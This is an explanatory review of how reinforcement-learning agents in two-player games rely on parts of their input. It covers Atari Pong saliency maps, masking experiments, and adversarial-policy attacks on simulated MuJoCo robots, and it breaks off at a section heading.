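# Which parts of the screen learned agents rely on in two-player video games

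## How a learned player sees a two-player game, and what relying on part of the screen means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. Researchers often test agents on video games because the game's score can serve as the reward. The agent usually receives the whole screen, as a human player does, but its choices may depend on only part of it, and a high score does not show which part.

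In a two-player game, part of the screen belongs to the agent and part to its opponent. An agent that plans chooses an action by representing what will follow from it, including the opponent's reply, so it needs information about the opponent. But an agent can also depend on the opponent's side for simpler reasons, and in some games it can win without that information. To find out what an agent depends on, researchers hide regions or objects and measure what changes, or they compute saliency maps, which score each pixel or object by its influence on the agent's output. To interpret the results, readers need to know what input the agent receives, whom it played in training, and what the researcher means by "relying".

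### From pixels to actions

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned the games of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into a test bed for learning programs. Their software passes joystick commands to the game, then returns the screen (160 pixels wide, 210 high, 128 colours) and the change in score, which serves as the reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven of these games from the images alone. Most later agents are based on their design.

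They first shrank each frame to a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels. One frame shows where a ball is but not where it is going, so they stacked the last four, and this stack is the agent's observation, written s. The stacked frames are not consecutive, because the agent acts only on every third or fourth frame, depending on the game (*Learning to Play*, 2026), and repeats its last action in between. Erasing the ball from only the newest frame does not hide it from the agent, because it is still visible in the other three.

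The network is convolutional: it slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a local pattern wherever that pattern occurs. Mnih and colleagues used 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 32 filters of 4 by 4, then a layer of 256 units that combines information from the whole picture, and one output per possible action. The network has no built-in concept of balls or paddles. A current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still teaches this design, with more filters and one extra layer.

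Each output is an action value, Q(s, a), which estimates the reward still to come if the agent takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (often 0.99), so the network estimates r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. During training, the algorithm compares Q(s, a) with r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next observation, and changes the network's weights to reduce the difference. Over millions of frames, these updates spread the credit for a point back to the strokes that earned it.

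Many agents have two different outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that produce a policy π(s), which gives a probability for each action, and a value estimate V(s), a single number that predicts the reward still to come. These networks received one frame at a time and carried information about earlier frames in an internal memory. Part of the screen can influence one output without influencing the other, so it matters which output a saliency map describes.

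### Pong

Pong is a simplified table tennis seen from above. According to Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the reference page for the Atari version, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left, and each tries to get the ball past the other's paddle. The interface offers six joystick commands, but a paddle can only move up, move down or stay. The agent receives +1 when it scores and −1 when the opponent scores, and the game ends when either side reaches 21 (*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The return of a game, its total undiscounted reward, therefore ranges from −21 to 21. For example, an agent that wins 21 to 4 has a return of 17.

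*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) lists a return of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human. The paper's pixel agents, trained with the widely used algorithm PPO, averaged 16.4 on the current version of the game and 20.9 on an older one. Returns from different versions are hard to compare because only the current one has a one-in-four chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new command.

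The moving objects on the screen are the ball and the two paddles. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the picture also contains the side walls and both players' scores. They also found that the agent's own paddle responds to commands in a surprisingly complicated way, and predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 actions. This alone gives an agent a reason to rely on the image of its own paddle.

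The left paddle is simpler. According to Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, it moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. By this description, neither the score nor the right paddle's position affects it. The left paddle therefore stays close to the ball's height, so its position can be used as a cue for where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues explain that this opponent easily catches a flat shot, but that a ball struck with the outermost 3 pixels of the 16-pixel paddle leaves at a steep angle and often gets past.

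### Scripted opponents and self-play

An opponent like this, which follows fixed rules written by the game's programmers, is called scripted. To the learning algorithm, it is another part of the environment with regular behaviour, like the walls. A stroke that beats it once will keep beating it, so an agent can earn a near-perfect return by perfecting that stroke.

In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself instead. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way long before the Atari work. Pong allows it too, in a two-player version with a learning agent on each paddle. As one agent improves, the other faces a changed opponent, and a stroke that used to win may stop winning. The page for that version, also titled Farama Foundation's *Pong*, describes a small scoring change that takes a point from a player who does not serve within two seconds. This prevents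 stalling but means that one side's loss is no longer always the other's gain.

The training opponent affects what an agent learns, but self-play does not guarantee that the agent responds well to its opponent. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) built the *FightLadder* benchmark around fighting games such as Street Fighter II, in which two characters punch and kick until one runs out of health or time runs out. They froze trained agents and then trained a new opponent to beat each one. The new opponent eventually won about 99% of matches against an agent that had practised only on the scripted opponent. Against agents from several kinds of self-play, it won between 88% and 100%, depending on the method and on which side of the screen the agent played. Human testers also beat the self-play agents fairly consistently with low kicks from a defensive posture.

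FightLadder's screen holds much more than Pong's. The agent receives colour images of 128 by 100 pixels that show both fighters and their movements, a health bar for each, and a round timer. "The opponent's side" therefore includes both the opponent's body, which gives information about possible incoming attacks, and the opponent's health bar. The health bar gives information about reward because, by default, the training reward for Street Fighter II weights damage dealt three times as heavily as damage suffered, with a bonus for winning. Hiding that bar would probably disturb the agent's value estimate more than its choice of the next kick, although this is a guess, not a measured result. The timer belongs to neither side, so anyone who compares reliance on the two sides has to decide how to classify it.

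### Hiding part of the observation

Most of the experiments on reliance come down to one operation. Let m be a function that takes an observation s and returns the same observation with a chosen part replaced by something else, the fill value. For images it can be written as

m(s) = (1 − M) · s + M · b

where M is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel (1 for "replace completely", 0 for "leave alone"), b is the fill, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. If M covers the left paddle and b is the background colour, m(s) is a Pong screen without an opponent. Greydanus and colleagues used a blurred copy of the frame as b and let M fade out smoothly around a point. For agents that receive a list of object positions instead of pixels, m overwrites or deletes entries in the list. The fill is never entirely innocent, since even a plain grey square introduces edges that were not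 there before.

Masking changes what the agent receives but not the game itself, so the left paddle keeps returning the ball behind the mask. Another common kind of experiment changes the game. *JAXtari* (2026), a recent reimplementation of the Atari games, includes Pong variants in which the opponent stands still after returning a shot or moves at random, while the agent still receives the full screen. A drop in score in these variants shows that the agent depended on how the opponent normally moves, which is related to, but different from, depending on seeing the opponent.

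### What "relying" can mean

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies 26 methods of explaining a model's decisions by how each removes information, which behaviour of the model it then examines, and how it summarises the result. The choice of behaviour matters most here because it gives "reliance" three different meanings.

The narrowest is output reliance: does the output change when the part is masked? For a single observation the measure is

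|π(s) − π(m(s))|

or the same expression with V or Q in place of π. Since π(s) is a list of probabilities, the bars stand for some distance between two lists, for instance the sum of the absolute differences. This is cheap to compute, and a researcher can do it for every patch of every frame. Saliency maps that work by masking are pictures of this quantity.

Return reliance concerns results. Write J(π) for the average return of an agent with policy π, and π∘m for the same agent when every observation passes through the mask before reaching it. The measure is

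J(π) − J(π∘m)

which in Pong comes out in points per game. Here the agent has to live with the consequences of its masked decisions, and an early mistake can lead it into positions that it would never otherwise have reached.

Training reliance concerns whether an agent that never saw the part can learn to play as well as one that did. To measure it, we compare J(π) with J(π₋), where π₋ is a policy trained from the start on m(s), by the same method and for the same time as π. This measures a property of the game and the training method, not how any particular finished agent makes its decisions.

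These measures can differ for the same object, as Delfosse and colleagues found with the left paddle in Pong, which is the opponent. Importance maps of their trained pixel agents marked the ball and both paddles, without singling out the left paddle as essential. Yet when the opponent was made invisible but kept playing, the same agents fell to the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on lists of objects. Agents trained with the opponent in the list averaged a return of 17.2, and their play also collapsed when it was hidden. Agents trained with the opponent deleted from the list averaged 17.5 and could play whether or not it was visible. Those agents also went without colours and a few other features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the opponent, but it does show that a return of 17.5 is attainable without it. Return reliance on the left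 paddle was therefore close to total in the agents trained with the opponent in the list, while training reliance was about nil.

Output reliance and return reliance can differ because the size of a change in an agent's action probabilities doesn't determine whether its action changes. Suppose an agent always takes its most probable action, as these agents did when Delfosse and colleagues tested them, and its probabilities for up, down and stay are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If masking shifts them to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the absolute changes sum to 0.76, but the paddle still goes up. If the probabilities are 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 at another moment, and masking shifts them to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the changes sum to only 0.04, but the paddle now goes down. The agent loses a point if the ball is about to arrive, but if the ball has just left its paddle, it often has time to undo a wrong move.

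Return reliance has its own weakness, because a fall in return doesn't show why the agent failed. A Pong agent trained on millions of frames with two paddles has never received a frame with only one. If it fails when the left paddle disappears, it may have lost information it was using, or the picture may be too unlike the frames it was trained on.

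## First saliency maps of game-playing agents, 2016 to 2018

### Gradient maps

A gradient map avoids giving the agent an unfamiliar picture because it removes nothing from the screen. It colours each pixel by the size of the derivative of the agent's output with respect to that pixel, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in the pixel. Researchers had drawn such maps for image classifiers since 2013, and by 2016 two groups had published them for Atari agents.

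Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the last layers of a network into two streams. One estimates the value V(s). The other estimates the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better action a is than the agent's average choice. They mapped

|∇ₛV(s)| and |∇ₛA(s, a\*)|

where a\* is the action with the highest advantage and ∇ₛ stands for the derivatives with respect to all input pixels. In the racing game Enduro, the value map marked the score and the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was faint on an open road and bright when a car was directly ahead. Wang and colleagues showed only two moments of play, as an illustration.

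In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) drew stronger conclusions from the same kind of map. In several games the maps highlighted the score digits, and they took this as support for their claim that the network based its estimates on the score. They suspected that this could hurt play in Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The second wall looks like the first except for the score, and agents of the time stalled at around 450 of 896 possible points. But a large derivative at the score only shows that the estimate would change if those pixels changed slightly, not that the agent plays worse because of them. Zahavy and colleagues proposed training an agent without the score pixels, which would have measured training reliance, but left that experiment for later.

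Gradient maps were also hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues explained that a derivative can reflect changes with no physical meaning. In Pong, for example, the ball can move or disappear, but it never becomes one per cent greyer along one edge. Derivatives can also miss the effect of a large change. Suppose an output equals min(1, 2x), where x is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. At x = 1 the derivative is zero, so the pixel appears dark on the map, even though erasing it (setting x to 0) would lower the output from 1 to 0.

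The size of the derivatives also caused practical problems. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports that one Breakout agent's policy gradients were too small to see without strong amplification, and that its value gradients around the ball looked arbitrary. The appearance of any such map therefore depends on how much its maker amplifies it. In a notebook comparing gradient maps with their own method on a single Breakout frame, Greydanus and colleagues multiplied the gradient maps by 1 for the policy and 15 for the value estimate, and their own maps by 200 and 100. Because these multipliers differ, readers can compare the locations of the bright areas across the maps but not their brightness.

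### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues made a visible change to the frame instead of a tiny one. They blurred a small patch, ran the network again and recorded how far its outputs moved. To blur the patch around pixel (i, j), they applied m(s) = (1 − M) · s + M · b to the newest frame s, which measures 80 by 80 pixels. Here b is a copy of s under a Gaussian blur of width 3, and the mask M is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the mask is 1 at its centre, it falls to 0.61 at 5 pixels away and 0.14 at 10.

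"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" (2018) used blurring rather than a plain grey square, because a grey square might, for example, make an image classifier more confident that a picture shows an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads its pixels into their surroundings, which the researchers interpreted as making the agent less certain where the ball is.

The score for the policy is half the squared change in its raw outputs, the numbers that the network computes for each action before it converts them to probabilities:

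S_π(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

Here π_u is the list of raw outputs, I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with only the last frame blurred. The double bars with the exponent mean "square the change for each action and add up". The score for the value estimate has the same form:

S_V(t, i, j) = ½ (V(I₁:ₜ) − V(I′₁:ₜ))²

To save time, Greydanus and colleagues computed scores only at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 positions instead of 6,400. They enlarged the result to the size of the game screen and laid it over the picture, with blue for the policy and red for the value estimate.

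Maps computed from raw outputs were sharper than maps computed from probabilities, but raw outputs can change while the policy stays the same. If blurring moves the raw outputs for three actions from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1), the score is 1.5, yet the probabilities are identical because they depend only on the differences between the outputs. Blurring has no effect on an evenly coloured background, so the score there is zero whatever the network has learned. Bright spots can appear only where the picture contains some contrast, which in Pong mostly means the ball, the paddles and the edges of the court.

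### The winning shot in Pong

The Pong agent trained for 40 million frames and beat the scripted opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues watched it play and first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. This strategy would require using the opponent's position.

The researchers changed their minds after examining saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes. In a typical frame with the ball approaching, the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. After the winning shot, it marked the ball and neither paddle. The researchers reasoned that the ball and the opponent move by fixed rules, so the agent hardly needs to check them in each frame, and that after the winning shot neither paddle could alter the outcome. They concluded that the agent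 had learned a precise series of actions that reliably wins a point, and took this as evidence of overfitting to one particular opponent.

The dark area around the ball shows only that the agent could do without a sharp image of the ball at that moment, not that it could do without the ball. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the newest frame, while the network's memory still held information from all the earlier ones. If the agent had already worked out the ball's path, blurring the ball for one frame would change little, even if the ball's position decided every move. The blurred ball is also still centred on the same spot, only fainter.

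In a blog post about the work, Greydanus (2017) called memory a major limitation of the method. In a preliminary test, the group shrank the values in the network's memory by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. This fits the idea that the agent stored the ball's path in memory, but the researchers pointed out that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

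A map also can't establish that the agent exploits determinism. The idea was reasonable because the original Atari games contain no randomness, according to the documentation of Gym, a standard interface to these games. An agent could in principle do very well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. But some versions add randomness. Pong-v0, for example, holds each command for a random number of frames and sometimes repeats the previous action, according to Farama's list of Pong versions. Greydanus and colleagues did not specify their Pong version, though their notebook uses the v0 version of Breakout. If they also used v0 for Pong, a fixed series of commands would often have missed the ball, and the agent would have had to use the screen to correct its paddle's position.

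The explanation of the second pattern also has a gap. Once the shot is certain to win, the agent's next action doesn't matter, so the ball is as irrelevant to its policy as the paddles are. The ball is still useful for estimating value, because a point is about to be scored. A bright ball at this stage is therefore good evidence of what the agent predicts, but poor evidence of how it wins.

Greydanus and colleagues did not test their claim that the agent had overfit to its opponent, which would have required changing the opponent. They had been more cautious in the 2017 workshop version, where they wrote that the agent ignored most of the screen "probably because" the ball and opponent were deterministic. Their interpretation also conflicts with later experiments in which Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle. The maps did not show what the agent depended on, though it may well have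 been fragile.

### Planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on agents whose main source of information they could largely control. They added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, a game of shooting at descending aliens. One pixel lit up to indicate the most probable action of a strong, already trained agent. They then trained new networks to predict that agent's actions. The hints gave these networks a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action during training but has nothing to do with the game. Control networks were trained the same way but with random hints, so they had to use the game itself.

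After 3 million frames, all the networks scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell by watching them play which had been trained with useful hints and which were controls. The saliency maps showed the difference clearly in all three games, with bright spots on the hint pixels for networks trained with useful hints and on objects in the game for the control networks.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a cue that a network depends on heavily. The Pong conclusion, however, needed evidence that when a region is dark, the agent isn't using it. The hint test provides little evidence of that because the hints were unusually easy to detect. Each frame contained a new instruction that the network could not reliably work out from memory, whereas the ball's next position usually follows from its last few.

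The researchers also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% (11 students) to 58.1% (18). When asked what the hint-trained agent mainly used, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterward. Since every student saw the plain videos first, watching a second time may explain part of the change, but the answers about the hint pixels suggest that the maps caused most of it.

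### Maps during training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved their agents every 10 million frames to see how the maps changed with training. The change was clearest in Breakout, where the bright areas were scattered at first. The policy map then settled on the ball and paddle, and the value map later highlighted the corner where the agent digs a tunnel through the bricks. In Space Invaders, the half-trained agents seemed to fire without aiming, and their maps centred on the shield in front of the ship. The fully trained agent's maps highlighted individual targets.

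The saliency maps for Pong changed less during training. Greydanus wrote in his post that the bright areas were at first spread evenly over the two paddles and the ball, and that the trained agent ignored the opponent during the kill shot. The conference paper describes only a slight shift towards the ball.

The maps from early in training need particular care, because blurring an object usually changes the output of even an untrained network, which has random weights and no strategy. Bright spots on both paddles at the start of training therefore don't mean that the agent began by relying on the opponent's paddle and later learned to ignore it. All the frames also came from games played by fully trained agents, so the younger agents were responding to positions that they might rarely have reached themselves.

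### Grad-CAM

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, returned to derivatives but took them at a later stage of the network. Their method, Grad-CAM, came from image classification. It uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter k produces a small grid Lᵏ that records how strongly it responds in each part of the picture. For a chosen action a with raw output hᵃ, the method gives every filter a weight,

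αₖᵃ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂hᵃ/∂Lᵏᵢⱼ

where Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average effect on hᵃ of a small increase in that filter's response. The map is then

Lᵃ = ELU(Σₖ αₖᵃ Lᵏ)

where ELU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the input. The result is smoother than a pixel-by-pixel gradient map and refers to one action, but it is also coarse, which is a drawback in a game where the ball is only a few pixels wide.

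Weitkamp and colleagues compared two Pong agents over 100 games each. One, trained for at least 40 million frames, averaged a return of 21.00 with zero variance, while the other, trained for 500,000 frames, averaged 14.99. The longer-trained agent won nearly every point with the same shot, hitting the ball high so that it bounced off the wall and down across the opponent's side, and then retreated to the lower right corner. The other agent followed the ball up and down, and in several frames its saliency map was bright at the ball as the agent moved to meet it.

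The researchers inferred that the stronger agent was mostly waiting to repeat a winning routine rather than reacting to the ball. Repetition alone doesn't show this. They used PongNoFrameskip-v4, which Farama lists as having neither random frame-skipping nor randomly repeated actions. In a game without randomness, an agent that always takes its most probable action will repeat itself from the same starting position, even if it responds to the ball at every step. To tell a memorised routine from a consistent reaction, someone would have to move the ball or delay the agent's stroke and see whether the paddle adjusts.

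To avoid favouring either agent, the researchers computed both agents' maps on frames from a game that one of them played by hand. But the stronger agent's own games consisted almost entirely of one repeated rally, so many of the positions in the human's game were probably unfamiliar to it. Its maps on those frames may show little about how it wins.

Weitkamp and colleagues also published maps that they found hard to interpret. In one Pong example, the map lit both paddles brightly and the rest of the court faintly, but not the ball. They suggested that this could still reflect some pattern the agent used. In BeamRider, a shooting game, some maps lit the space beside the enemies instead of the enemies themselves, and they suggested that the agent might be calculating trajectories or safe positions. They did not test either suggestion, and they could have made a similar one about almost any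 map. They left quantitative evaluation to future work. Later studies, such as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), evaluated blur-type maps quantitatively.

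## Hiding the opponent from agents trained against each other, 2019 to 2022

Greydanus and colleagues suspected that their Pong agent had overfit to its opponent, but they did not test this by changing the opponent. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues changed both the opponent and the agent's view of it, using simulated robots instead of Atari games. They found that hiding the opponent could make an agent much worse or much better, depending on which opponent it faced.

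### Positions instead of pixels

The agents came from Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI, who had released the trained networks in 2018. Each agent moves the joints of a body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids in a round arena try to make each other fall, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies. Bansal and colleagues trained the agents by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps.

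These agents receive a list of numbers giving the positions, velocities and contact forces of their own joints, and the positions of the opponent's joints. A researcher can hide the opponent's position, and nothing else, by overwriting the right entries, without having to find the opponent in an image or decide how much of its surroundings to blur. The agent also doesn't have to learn to pick the opponent out of an image, as an agent trained on pixels does. However, the contact forces stay in the list, so the agent can still detect a collision when the opponent's position is hidden.

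If u stands for the entries about the agent's own body and o for those about the opponent, the mask is

m(u, o) = (u, c)

where the fill value c is a typical starting position of the opponent, the same at every step. Everything in u keeps changing as usual, and the network's weights stay as they were. A masked runner halfway down the course receives its own current posture and speed, along with a blocker that has apparently never moved.

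### You Shall Not Pass

Gleave and colleagues tested the runner against two blockers, the ordinary opponent from self-play and an attacker. The attacker had trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps to beat a frozen copy of this runner. It drops to the ground and stays there in contorted positions, yet the runner usually fails to reach the line.

The ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the normal runner and 78% against the masked one. The attacker won 86% against the normal runner, but the masked runner beat it 99% of the time. Each figure comes from 1,000 games. Since the blocker wins whenever the runner fails to cross the line, we can restate them all as wins for the runner:

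| Blocker | Normal runner wins | Masked runner wins | Return reliance on the blocker's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 22% | 31 points |
| Attacker | 14% | 99% | −85 points |

The last column is the win rate with the opponent visible minus the win rate with the opponent hidden, J(π) − J(π∘m). It is negative in the second row because the runner wins more often when the opponent is hidden.

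This runner probably loses to the ordinary blocker because it cannot see the body it has to dodge. Unfamiliar input is an unlikely explanation for the 22%, since the 99% shows that the runner could still run with the frozen numbers in its input.

### Information and physical contact

An opponent can physically block or trip the runner, and the runner's observations of its posture can lead the runner's network to choose bad actions. In a normal game both happen at once. The mask removes only the effect of the observations. The attacker's body is still solid and on the course, so it can still block or trip the runner. If the attacker had been winning by tripping the runner, a masked runner should trip at least as often. A masked runner almost never loses, so the attacker must have been winning through the runner's observations. The videos are consistent with this. Gleave (2020) notes in *Physically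 realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, his own account of the work, that the attacker never touches its victim in You Shall Not Pass or Kick and Defend.

The attacker also receives the runner's position, so it probably did not move exactly the same way against both runners. This weakens the argument only slightly, because the attacker was free to obstruct the masked runner and failed to do so.

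Strangeness alone doesn't explain the attacker's success either. Gleave and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random and a limp one that exerted no force. Neither resembles a self-play opponent, yet both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the Sumo games. (In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, which suggests that the kickers often miss on their own.) The researchers then recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity that an ordinary opponent produced. Under that model, the attacker produced the least likely activity of any opponent, but the random opponent's was only slightly more likely, even though that opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend.

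### A circular ranking

The results from You Shall Not Pass do not fit a single ranking from best to worst, which people usually assume is possible for players of a sport. The attacker beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the attacker. Gleave compares this to rock-paper-scissors. The closest of these matchups is the normal runner's 53% against the ordinary blocker. Even without the full cycle, the results would rule out a ranking, because the normal runner does better than the masked runner against the ordinary blocker but worse against the attacker.

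Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its earlier versions is getting better in general. Gleave suggests that agents trained by self-play may have been open to attack because this assumption failed.

### Results in the other games

Gleave and colleagues reported that the pattern was clearest in You Shall Not Pass and that the trend in the other games was similar. A later replication, described in the undated web article *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same result in You Shall Not Pass but not the similar trend in the other games. The replication used new attackers trained against the same released agents and compared win rates with and without a mask. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner won about 99% of games against the attacker, and its win rate against the ordinary blocker fell from about 50% to between 19% and 25% (the article's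 text and table differ slightly).

In both Sumo games, however, masking lowered the win rate against every attacker. In Kick and Defend the effects were erratic. Masking raised one kicker's win rate from about 17% to 43% and 59% against two of the three attackers, but the masked kicker almost never beat the third. Another kicker scored against a limp goalkeeper in 60% of games when it could see the goalkeeper and in 0.5% when it could not. Seeing a motionless goalkeeper can't help that much, so the mask itself must have disabled the kicker. The Kick and Defend results are therefore weak evidence about whether seeing the opponent was useful.

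The replication team blamed the fill value. They explained that the observation gives the opponent's position relative to the agent, and that they froze this relative position. Suppose the opponent starts 4 metres ahead and the agent walks 3 metres towards it. The correct entry is now 1 metre, but the frozen entry is still 4, as if the opponent had backed away 3 metres. According to the team, the original code instead updated the relative position as the agent moved, which kept the imaginary opponent at one spot in the arena. If they are right about the code, the two groups meant different things by a "static" value, and the difference may have reversed the result.

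### Blinding the attacker

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) ran the reverse test in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, hiding the victim from the attacker. They took trained attackers, set every entry about the victim in their input to zero, and had them play the same released agents.

Bui and colleagues compared five kinds of opponent. The first was the ordinary one from self-play. The second, ADRL, used the attack method of Gleave and colleagues, and the third, APL, used a method that Guo and colleagues had published in 2021. The last two, APIL and E-APIL, used Bui and colleagues' own methods. In both, a second network learns to imitate the victim, and the attacker receives that network's prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. In E-APIL, the second network also learns to play well against the attacker.

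The table gives each opponent's results against the victim in per cent, first with normal observations and then blinded.

| Game | Ordinary | ADRL | APL | APIL | E-APIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, wins | 38 → 1 | 56 → 48 | 68 → 65 | 58 → 62 | 67 → 68 |
| Kick and Defend, wins | 28 → 28 | 48 → 48 | 80 → 80 | 85 → 85 | 89 → 89 |
| Sumo Humans, wins | 7 → 3 | 22 → 0 | 36 → 1 | 73 → 69 | 72 → 66 |
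| Sumo Humans, wins and ties | 7 → 7 | 61 → 83 | 77 → 62 | 88 → 83 | 87 → 80 |
| Sumo Ants, wins | 39 → 13 | 10 → 7 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| Sumo Ants, wins and ties | 56 → 42 | 41 → 38 | 81 → 64 | 81 → 81 | 80 → 79 |

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker's win rate dropped from 38% to 1%, about as low as the limp body's in the earlier experiment. The blocker has to meet the runner to stop it, so it needs the runner's position. Some of the drop may come from the fill value, since a list of zeros is a less natural input than a typical starting position. The ADRL and APL attackers received the same zeros and lost only 8 and 3 points, so they evidently win with a routine that needs little information about the runner. This fits the masked-runner result, since the attack works through what the runner observes.

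Win rates differ between studies, so comparisons within one study are safer. The attack method of Gleave and colleagues had a win rate of 86% in their own study, about 70% in the replication and 56% in this study, against what should be the same runner.

Sumo Humans gave the opposite result. A sumo attacker loses as soon as it falls, so it can't lie on the ground. Gleave and colleagues' attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the arena, and one victim usually fell over while trying to tackle it. When Bui and colleagues blinded the ADRL and APL attackers in this game, both almost never won. But the ADRL attacker also lost less often, in 17% of games instead of 39%, because many more games ended in ties. Its win rate minus its loss rate was −17 percentage points with or without blinding, while the APL attacker's fell from +13 to −37. Whether the ADRL attacker relied on seeing its victim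 therefore depends on how ties are scored.

The APIL and E-APIL attackers kept most of their wins in Sumo Humans. Bui and colleagues credit the imitator, which let the attackers partly anticipate the victim. But the imitator computes its predictions from the current state of the game, so the attackers still received information about the victim through it. The table does not include a test in which the attackers keep their view of the victim but lose the predictions.

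The Kick and Defend row is hard to believe and best disregarded. All five win rates are the same with and without the mask, as are the five rates for wins and ties combined. Even if the mask made no difference, chance should have moved some of them by a point or two over 1,000 games. The researchers may have used the same random starting positions in both tests, with attackers that ignore the kicker entirely, or the mask may not have taken effect, or someone may have copied the row. The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023), has the same figures and doesn't explain them.

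### When it helps to see the opponent

In theory, extra information should never hurt a decision-maker. Let U(a, o) be the expected return of action a when the opponent is in position o. Then

E[maxₐ U(a, o)] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a, o)]

where E is the average over the opponent's positions. The left side is the result of choosing the best action for each position, and the right side is the result of choosing one action without looking. The left can't be smaller, because an agent that sees the opponent is free to ignore it. Gleave and colleagues point out that their runner violates this principle. The inequality assumes that the agent really does choose the best action for every position. Training gives a network good responses to positions that came up in training, and nothing guarantees its responses to the rest. Nor does the network know when to stop paying attention.

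They proposed that the danger grows with the number of entries the opponent controls. In Sumo Humans, where the opponent's joints take up 24 entries, their attackers won 87%, 63% and 44% of games against three victims. In Sumo Ants, with 15 entries, the attackers never won more than 12%. These results are consistent with the proposal, but ants and humanoids also differ in other ways. Bui and colleagues observed that a Sumo Ants victim can often force a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent, which would keep an attacker's win rate low even if the victim were easy to mislead.

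In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner wins more games overall than the runner that can see its opponent if more than about 27% of its games are against the attacker and the rest are against the ordinary blocker. Seeing the opponent raises the runner's win rate by 31 points against the ordinary blocker and lowers it by 85 points against the attacker, so masking helps when 85p exceeds 31(1 − p), where p is the fraction of games against the attacker. This threshold holds only for that attacker. A new attacker trained against the masked runner could not mislead it with its posture but could still learn to block it.

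An agent can also learn to be misled less while still seeing its opponent. Gleave describes further training in which the victim played half its games against the attacker and half against an ordinary opponent. The victim then resisted that attacker and did only slightly worse in ordinary play. A new attacker trained against the improved victim won by tripping it up, which suggests that posture alone no longer worked.

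The two masking experiments, mainly the one in You Shall Not Pass, suggest that seeing the opponent helps an agent against the kind of play it met in training but can hurt it badly against unfamiliar play optimised to exploit it. Other unfamiliar play, such as a limp or flailing body, did the runner in that game little harm. Return reliance on the opponent's side therefore depends on both the agent and the opponent, and can change sign when the opponent changes. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents collapsed when the left paddle was hidden, but they always faced the same scripted opponent, so the result doesn't show how seeing a different opponent would have affected their play.

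## Tests of whether saliency maps and masks can be trusted, 2019 to 2025

### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

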